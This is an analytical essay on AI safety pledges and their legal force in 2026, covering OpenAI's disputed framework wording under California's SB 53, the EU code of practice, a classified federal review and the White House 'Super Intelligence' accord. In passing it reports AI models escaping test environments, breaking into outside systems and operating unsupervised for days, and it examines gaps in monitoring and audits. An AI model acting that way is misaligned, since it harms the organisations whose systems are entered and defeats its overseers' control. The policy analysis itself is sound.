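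The dispute is about one row of a table in the framework. In the safeguards column, OpenAI wrote that High cybersecurity models "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". In the risks column, it wrote that a model able to get around OpenAI's controls could undermine the company's handling of every other risk. That sentence begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which means the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

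The Midas Project read the safeguards column as written and concluded that, because GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity, any large-scale internal deployment required the safeguards. OpenAI read the two columns together and concluded that the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. The company called its wording "ambiguous" in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, and promised to make the intended meaning clearer in future versions.

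The table gives some support to OpenAI's reading. Its safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and a safeguard against a specific risk has little purpose where that risk doesn't exist. But the requirement already states one condition, "for large-scale internal deployment", and that was the obvious place for OpenAI to add a second if it wanted one. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

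A second table in the framework doesn't settle the matter. Its row on long-range autonomy requires a "misalignment" safeguards report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories". Read alone, that condition would apply to every model OpenAI rates High in biology, including several it released before GPT-5.3-Codex. But the row lists responses to long-range autonomy, so it more naturally applies to models that have both long-range autonomy and a High or Critical capability, a reading that favors OpenAI.

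A third table is worse for the company because it lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one kind of evidence that could show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. On this approach, the company has to demonstrate a model's lack of autonomy as part of the safeguards process, in a report on how well its safeguards work, and cannot use it as a reason to skip that process.

OpenAI would have had trouble demonstrating it. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledges that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests, which measure related abilities. It also acknowledges that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on the risks of internal deployment. OpenAI told Nolan that the proxy tests had found no long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

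OpenAI also handled two uncertainties in opposite ways. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but it applied the High safeguards against misuse because it could not rule this out. It also had no robust test for autonomy, but there it treated the lack of evidence as enough reason not to assume the model had that capability. The framework may allow this, but it is hard to call cautious.

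The critics' reading of the safeguards column is better, but OpenAI's reading of the whole framework is reasonable enough that it isn't clear the company breached it. A court might resolve that doubt either way. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but they tend to interpret laws that impose penalties narrowly. A safety framework under SB 53 resembles a contract in that the company writes it, and a penalty law in that violating it can lead to a fine.

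No public ruling or penalty has followed. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. IBTimes UK reports two claims from the November lawsuit, and neither is a separate claim under SB 53. A case could still come. When the state subpoenaed OpenAI, it said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)).

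The break-in at Hugging Face weakened OpenAI's defence for later models. The models involved reportedly operated on their own for days, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. The break-in doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

### The EU code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Cohere were among the companies that agreed to sign all of it, according to thezvi's *The Week in AI Governance*. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the others as overreach, especially on copyright.

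The EU AI Act imposes the main legal duties on the makers of the most capable models, whether or not they sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A signatory can use the code to show that it is meeting these duties. If it withdrew, it would have the same duties but would have to show compliance another way.

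The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, several hundred times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

thezvi welcomed the signatures because they strengthened the companies' commitments and introduced "an enforcement mechanism". That is right in practice, with one qualification. The Commission fines companies for breaking the Act, and breaking the code is only evidence of that. A signatory that departs from the code may still persuade the Commission that it has met the same duty by other means.

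### Why lawyers prefer "aim to"

If a company can be penalized for breaking a promise, its lawyers have a reason to remove or soften the promise. Lawyers rarely explain this publicly when they advise AI companies, but some do when they advise on climate disclosures. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, advises public companies that "it may be prudent" to describe their climate initiatives "in aspirational terms" instead of committing to specific results. It makes an exception for companies that are actively working towards their goals within a set time and are ready to report on their progress.

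The advice is sensible for the companies. A company that promises to cut its emissions by 40% by 2030 and cuts them by 30% is in greater legal danger than one that "aspires to a cleaner future" and cuts nothing, even though the first has done more for the climate.

OpenAI's response to the Midas Project shows how the same pressure could affect a safety framework. The company promised to clarify its wording, which would help readers, but the clearer version would require safeguards in fewer cases than the critics' reading does. Johnston thought SB 53 already set a very low bar. As he described it, companies must adopt a plan of their choice, may change it as needed, and must not violate it or lie about it.

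Liability can also discourage openness. OpenAI itself supplied the figure of more than 80 incidents in California's complaint. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the attorney general's office also says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, so the full scope of the problem is unknown. A lawyer at a rival company could conclude that it is safer to investigate less and write less down. SB 53's reporting duties partly counteract that incentive, since a company that hides a critical incident risks a separate penalty.

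How much a company gains from softer wording depends on the law. The table below uses an invented company that is about to release a frontier model and is large enough for all three laws to apply.

| What the company does | Deception law | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises a specific safety test, then skips it | Possible breach, if the promise mattered to customers | Breach, if the promise is in its framework | Possible breach, unless it assessed the risk in another way |
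| Openly deletes the promise, then skips the test | Probably no breach | Probably no breach, if it publishes the change and its reasons in time | Possible breach, unless it assessed the risk in another way |
| Promises "appropriate" testing, then runs a token test | Hard to prove | Hard to prove | Possible breach, whatever it promised |

Under deception law, a company can avoid most of its legal risk by promising less. SB 53 limits this a little, because a large developer can't omit a required subject and must publicly explain its changes. Under the AI Act, deleting a promise gains the company almost nothing, because the duty to assess the risk comes from the Act.

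Enforcement is therefore most likely to weaken the text of pledges where the law does nothing except enforce them. There is little direct evidence of how often this has happened. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, but it gave other reasons, and the timing alone doesn't show that the law influenced the decision. Companies can also separate the two kinds of promise, as Anthropic and OpenAI do by having one document for their legal duties and another for their own safety policy. Lawyers can then keep the first modest without necessarily changing the second. Readers can check which document contains a promise before assuming that SB 53 enforces it.

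Legal risk also makes the remaining firm promises more informative. In 2023 a company could write "we will" with little risk. If it writes the same words in a framework that a state can enforce, and its lawyers leave them in, it probably expects to keep the promise.

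## June to December 2026: the federal review framework and the White House accord

Readers can analyze a pledge only if it has been published. In the summer of 2026, the US government set up a voluntary review of new AI models but kept the details private. In September, six companies signed a one-page accord with President Trump, and its text is public.

### A review framework that outsiders cannot read

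An executive order of 2 June 2026 created the review, which takes place before a model's release and can last up to 30 days. Companies do not need a licence. The order focuses on hacking. According to Just Security, it instructs the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, to work with other agencies on "a classified benchmarking process" that measures models' cybersecurity capabilities. The agencies also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" subject to review.

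Officials finished the detailed framework by 1 August, as the order required, but the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On 4 August the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to discuss the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy.

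They had reason to be, because, as Semafor pointed out, a company that missed the briefing might have to decide whether to opt in without having seen the terms. The public also cannot name anything a participating company has promised not to do. The outline of the scheme does not settle whether a company that opts in must wait until the review ends, or whether it may release a model that does badly.

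There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to handle them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the government most. Neither reason applies to the rules on how long a company must wait or what happens after a bad result.

Just Security mainly objects that the scheme is voluntary, so it cannot restrain a developer that chooses not to join. This is true of any pledge. Because of the scheme's secrecy, the public also cannot tell whether a developer that did join is keeping its word.

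### The accord, part by part

On 29 September Trump posted the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on Truth Social. "Super Intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence, not unusually powerful AI. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reports that Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". The body of the accord refers to "frontier models", which it does not define.

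The text is 308 words long, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. The first two sentences forbid nothing; in them the signatories say they believe that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely, and that this starts with robust processes for finding and fixing problems. The rest consists of four "layers of controls and audits", an agreement to meet, and a remark about future law. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quote most of it. "Alignment" in the first row means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers want.

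| Part | What a company is to do | Ruled out | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Training a frontier model with no monitoring | What counts as "robust", and which dangers to add to the three named |
| Internal team | "Empower" a team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Giving nobody this job | The team's size, and whether it can stop a release |
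| External auditor | "Partner with" an independent auditor or evaluator to assess the controls | Relying only on the company's own staff | Which auditor, what it may see, and how often it checks |
| Board committee | Have an independent committee of directors receive reports and ensure that problems get fixed | Keeping the auditor's reports from the committee | Who counts as independent, and how often the committee meets |
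| Regular meetings | Meet the other companies to set standards and best practices | Never meeting them | What the standards contain, and whether to adopt them |
| Possible later law | Nothing | Nothing | Whether to support such a law |

The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as dangers. It introduces them with "areas like", so the list is open, but a company that monitored only those three would still comply with the wording. The accord does not mention theft of model weights or require companies to publish a report on each significant new model, both of which were covered in the companies' 2023 promises to the White House.

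### Whether the companies promised anything

The middle columns of the table treat the four layers as promises, but some critics read them as advice. Connor Martin, a former deputy director of CFIUS, the US foreign-investment committee, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that the wording is "conspicuously noncommittal". He quotes the sentence that introduces the layers, "we believe each company should implement" them, and says the word "will" appears only where the companies agree to meet. AI Central also says the text uses "should" throughout. But Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the signatories committed to the measures whether or not they become law.

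Some of the accord's wording supports each account. In the last sentence, the signatories call the controls and audits critical to a safe future and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", so AI Central is wrong about "should". That commitment covers only the companies that signed. The earlier sentence is a recommendation to the industry, because "each company" could be any developer, including one that never came to the White House.

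The accord is best read as a promise by the six companies to put all four layers in place. Although "are committed to" often describes an attitude, as in "committed to excellence", here it refers to implementing these specific controls and audits, and the document's title includes the words "Joint Commitment". If one of the companies announced that it would never use an outside auditor, it could not defend itself by saying that it had only offered an opinion about what companies should do.

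Martin is right that nothing in the accord compels a company to act, although one that lied to customers about its audits might face a deception case. The promise also had no deadline, so throughout October and November a signatory without an auditor could truthfully say it was still looking for one.

### Training, testing and "unintended" hacking

The first layer goes further than the 2023 commitments in one way. The 2023 commitments tied red-teaming to major public releases, but the accord requires controls "during training and deployment" and does not limit "deployment" to public release. A company that let its staff use an unmonitored frontier model for six months would struggle to argue that it had complied.

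It is less certain that the accord's clause on unintended hacking covers testing. Mascellino connects the clause to incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed in the preceding months. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. A lawyer could argue that a test is neither training nor deployment, and adding the word "testing" would have removed that doubt. But the argument is weak, since developers test models throughout training and the clause would make little sense if it excluded the recent incidents.

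Companies also promise controls that ensure their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The phrase "in unintended ways" must apply to both verbs, because companies have good reason to let models attack practice systems in controlled tests. "Unintended" presumably means unintended by the company, so the clause would not cover an intrusion if employees deliberately pointed a model at a competitor's servers, though criminal law might.

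One unintended intrusion would not prove a breach either, because the companies promised controls, and even good controls sometimes fail. But a company whose models broke into outside systems every month would find it much harder to call its controls "robust".

### What the auditor is there to check

External auditors will assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This is narrower than assessing whether a model is safe, or whether the controls are good enough.

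A company might set an alarm to alert staff when a model under test contacts more than 100 outside addresses, and an auditor might confirm that it sounds at the 101st. If the model later broke into a hospital's records after contacting only two addresses, the alarm would not sound. The auditor's favourable report would still be accurate, because the alarm worked as the company intended. An auditor with a wider assignment would have asked why the limit was 100.

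A good auditor would probably still raise the question, but the accord does not oblige the company to ask for that opinion. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor and no single method of testing, so each company arranges its own audit. Two companies could announce that they had passed, one after three months of attempted break-ins and the other after a week of reading policy documents, and nothing in the accord would make the difference public.

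Audits could reasonably start with controls. An auditor can use methods from other industries to check whether an alarm works, whereas experts disagree about how to show that a frontier model is safe. A narrow audit that someone can perform may be more useful than a broad one that relies on guesswork, provided nobody presents the narrow audit as proof that the model is safe.

### Five acts

The first column of this table lists things that the accord does not rule out and that a signatory might want to do to save money or time, or to avoid embarrassment. For each one, the last column gives a similar act that the accord does rule out, because listing only the gaps would make the accord seem weaker than it is.

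| What the company does | Outcome | A similar act that is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Releases a model the day after a bad audit | Left to the company | Never fixing the problem |
| Keeps the audit from the public | Not covered | Keeping the audit from the board committee |
| Chooses a friendly auditor | Left to the company | Having its own employees do the external audit |
| Continues training at full speed after discovering a danger | Not covered | Training with no monitoring |
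| Tells nobody outside about a break-in by its AI agents | Not covered | Detecting the break-in and doing nothing about its cause |

The answer in the first row depends on how serious the audit's findings are. The internal team and the board committee must both make sure that the company fixes any problem, but it can release the model before doing so. If the auditor found that an alarm missed one attempt in five, the company could release the model and repair the alarm months later. Critics could quote the opening sentences, which call for companies to resolve issues "promptly", but those sentences express a belief rather than a commitment. If the auditor found no working monitoring, releasing the model would break the first layer, which requires controls during deployment.

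The signatories say that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. This aim explains why they want audits but does not oblige them to publish any, and an audit that people cannot read gives them little reason to feel more confident.

The word "independent" rules out the company's own staff but still leaves the company a wide choice of auditors. A consultancy that earns most of its income from one AI company and hopes to renew the contract is independent in the sense that the company does not own it. CFIUS has a stricter rule, which bars an outside monitor from owing a fiduciary duty to the parties it monitors. The accord could have adopted that rule, or at least required companies to name their auditors so that others could check for conflicts of interest.

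The accord sets no limit on training, even though Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called earlier in September for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI had endorsed the idea. AI Central observes that the accord requires less than its signatories had publicly demanded. Companies can still choose to hold back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but the accord would not have required OpenAI to do so.

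The fifth act matters most to anyone whose systems an AI agent might enter. The accord covers detecting and fixing problems inside the company, and it entitles only the members of the board committee to a report. A company could discover that its agents had copied a hospital's files, fix the fault, inform its directors and tell neither the hospital nor the government. The law may require more, since California already makes large developers report critical safety incidents to the state. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents before they signed, so they have been more open than the accord requires.

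### Who signed and who did not

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's signature came from its president, Greg Brockman. Elon Musk also signed. Several other executives attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. They included:

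- Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft;
- Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon;
- Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir;
- Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chip maker AMD.

A company that attended without signing did not necessarily refuse. The accord concerns developers of frontier models, which may explain why AMD is missing, though Nvidia also makes most of its money from chips and did sign. It does not explain why Microsoft and Amazon are missing, since both develop their own AI models.

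Only five of the sixteen companies that made the 2023 commitments signed this accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The eleven that did not are Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Microsoft, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. No developer based outside the United States signed, so the accord does not cover companies such as Mistral and DeepSeek.

The scope of Musk's signature is also slightly unclear. Republic World lists him as signing for xAI, but the White House counted SpaceX among the signatories in December. Musk runs several companies, so people could dispute whether "each of our companies" covers a frontier model trained by one of the others.

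Trump's signature gives the accord prestige but adds no duties, and the government does not promise to inspect anything, appoint auditors or receive reports. The accord also does not mention two bodies that Trump has discussed. He said that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not specify how it would work. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

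### The argument over the accord

When asked whether the agreement was binding, Trump answered, "I think it's morally binding". He also called it "almost like a constitution". He acknowledged relying on the companies to check themselves, and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" (The Daily News' *AI companies will ‘self-police,’ Trump says* (2026)). He has rejected calls for a slowdown because he believes the United States must keep its lead over China.

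The comparison with a constitution is weak because a constitution usually has courts to interpret and enforce it. The accord has nobody in that role, and it sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. "Morally binding" fairly describes a promise without penalties. It suggests that a company would deserve blame for breaking the accord, but outsiders can only blame it for breaches they know about.

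Zuckerberg made more modest claims. He called the accord "a start" and later wrote that it was "a significant positive step" for the leaders of every major American lab to commit to robust controls and several layers of review. He thought these commitments should make people more confident that the technology would work as intended. Pichai called the accord "historic and consequential", and Amodei described it as a way "to win safely".

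Zuckerberg has a point that several layers of checks help. If the internal team misses a fault, the auditor may find it, and if managers ignore the auditor, the directors will still have the report. The safeguard fails when all the layers share a weakness. A company that chooses the auditor and the directors and writes the standard for its own controls could create such a weakness unintentionally, for example by omitting the same danger from what every layer checks.

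Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that the accord was "deeply unimpressive" and left companies to decide what safety means. Jeannie Paterson, of the University of Melbourne, feared that companies left to regulate themselves might adopt "only minimal safeguards". Much of the wording supports Weatherall, since each company decides what is "robust", who is "independent" and what its controls are intended to do. But her criticism applies more to the quality of the safeguards than to their existence, because the accord commits each company to having an external auditor and a board committee, however it defines those terms.

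In Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". Martin argues more specifically that the accord leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged. Slowing down would mean moving money, staff and computing power from capability to reliability, which makes business sense only if extra spending on safety returns as much as extra spending on capability. He calls some of the accord's ideas promising, including independent evaluators and board oversight, but thinks other parties will have to create the conditions for them to work.

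That argument is strong on the pace of development, which the accord does not mention, but weaker on audits. An audit costs little compared with training a frontier model, so a company might well pay for one to reassure customers or investors even if its other incentives stayed the same. It is harder to say whether the company would also delay a profitable release because of what the auditor found, and the accord does not require it to.

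AI Central, a little-known newsletter, takes a more cynical view. It argues that every signatory already operates all four layers, so the accord commits them to nothing new, and that the companies will gain if Congress later turns it into law, because smaller competitors would have to pay for teams and auditors that the six already have. The accord's remark that it "may make sense" to put these steps into law gives this view some support. But draft state and federal rules already include requirements for internal controls and outside audits, so the companies may have expected such a law and written down the version they could accept.

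The claim that nothing in the accord is new looks doubtful, because the White House then gave the companies until the end of the year to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor. It would have had little reason to do so if every company already had both.

The least discussed part of the one-page accord may have practical effects under antitrust law, which limits cooperation between rivals and can apply when competitors meet to agree on standards. In his September essay, Amodei had asked the government to relax those limits for safety work. Martin thinks it is unclear whether Trump's signature endorses that request, but he thinks companies could plausibly take it as a sign that federal enforcers would not object. The signature does not change the law, and a later administration could object to the same meetings.

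### The dates announced on 3 December

On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies and set deadlines. CNA (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* both carried a Reuters report on the White House's statement about the meeting. The Russian state news agency Sputnik quoted a further sentence, about a roadmap, in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

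| Subject | Accord of 29 September | White House statement of 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Empower one | Form one by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Partner with one to assess the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026 "to monitor model safety" |
| Internal controls | Implement robust ones | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
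| Board committee | Designate one | "Will aim to" have it meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |
| Regular meetings | Meet regularly | No date reported |
| Possible later law | May make sense over time | No date reported |

The deadline for hiring an auditor closes the largest gap in timing. A company that has not hired one by 1 January 2027 will have missed the deadline and can no longer say it is still looking. The same applies to a company without an internal team. Outsiders will need the company to announce what it has done to meet both requirements, since a contract with an auditor can remain private.

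The statement also describes the auditor's job differently. "To monitor model safety" suggests a continuing check on the models themselves, which is wider than assessing whether controls operate as intended. If the companies agreed to that, the December meeting strengthened the third layer considerably. But an official was probably summarising, because the statement describes steps for implementing the accord. The auditors' contracts would show which description is right, and a company that wanted credit for the wider job could publish that part of its contract.

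The roadmap is the easiest item to check, because the companies have to announce it. By 31 December a company must publish only a plan for technical controls, and the plan could give 2029 as the date for finishing them. The roadmap has to cover controls that monitor "alignment", whereas the accord also requires companies to monitor capabilities. The controls are now meant to stop models from entering systems in "unexpected" ways, where the accord says "unintended". If a model has already escaped from its test environment three times, a fourth escape would be hard to call unexpected, although it would still be unintended. These differences are probably due to loose drafting. The accord's own wording still applies, so a reader should compare each roadmap with the accord rather than with the December summary.

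The White House says the signatories "committed to" having "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027. "Committed to" is firm, but "minimum" is harder to interpret. It could mean one minimum shared by all six companies, which would fit their agreement to meet and set standards. It could also mean that each company writes its own, as "internal" suggests. In that case there could be six different minimums, and a company could meet the deadline with a standard so low that it changed nothing, which would confirm Paterson's worry about minimal safeguards. If the companies publish their standards, readers can settle the question by comparing two of them.

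The commitment on the board committee has the weakest wording, "will aim to", so a company whose committee first meets in March can say that its directors were unavailable sooner. Scheduling one meeting in eight weeks is easier than hiring an auditor in four, even though directors are busy and the six boards may have needed time to choose suitable members. Yet the White House reported the auditor's deadline without a similar qualifier. The committee is important despite being listed last, because it is the only body outside management that the accord makes responsible for getting problems fixed.

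The order of the dates is also a problem. An auditor hired on 31 December might have no minimum standard to check against until the end of January, and neither date applies to the first audit. A committee that met on time could therefore review the company's compliance before receiving any report from the auditor. Setting a date for the first completed audit would have made the other two much more useful.

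Under the terms the White House described, a signatory can still do all five things in the earlier table: release a model after a bad audit, keep the findings from the public, choose a friendly auditor, train without pausing and stay silent about a break-in. The December meeting mostly set dates for the companies to set up their checks, without settling what happens if a check turns up a problem.

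The Super Intelligence Force could ask each company for the name of its auditor, the text of its minimum standards and the date of its committee's meeting, and include the answers in its report. The force's 120 days, counted from Trump's announcement, end on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' last deadline.

However, all of these dates come from the government's account of a meeting, which the companies may remember differently. The accord has six signatures on it, while the December statement is the White House's description of what the signatories "agreed" and "committed" to. A company that missed a deadline could say that it had described a plan and officials had turned it into a promise. Readers can check whether each company's own announcement repeats the date and the verb "agreed" or "committed."
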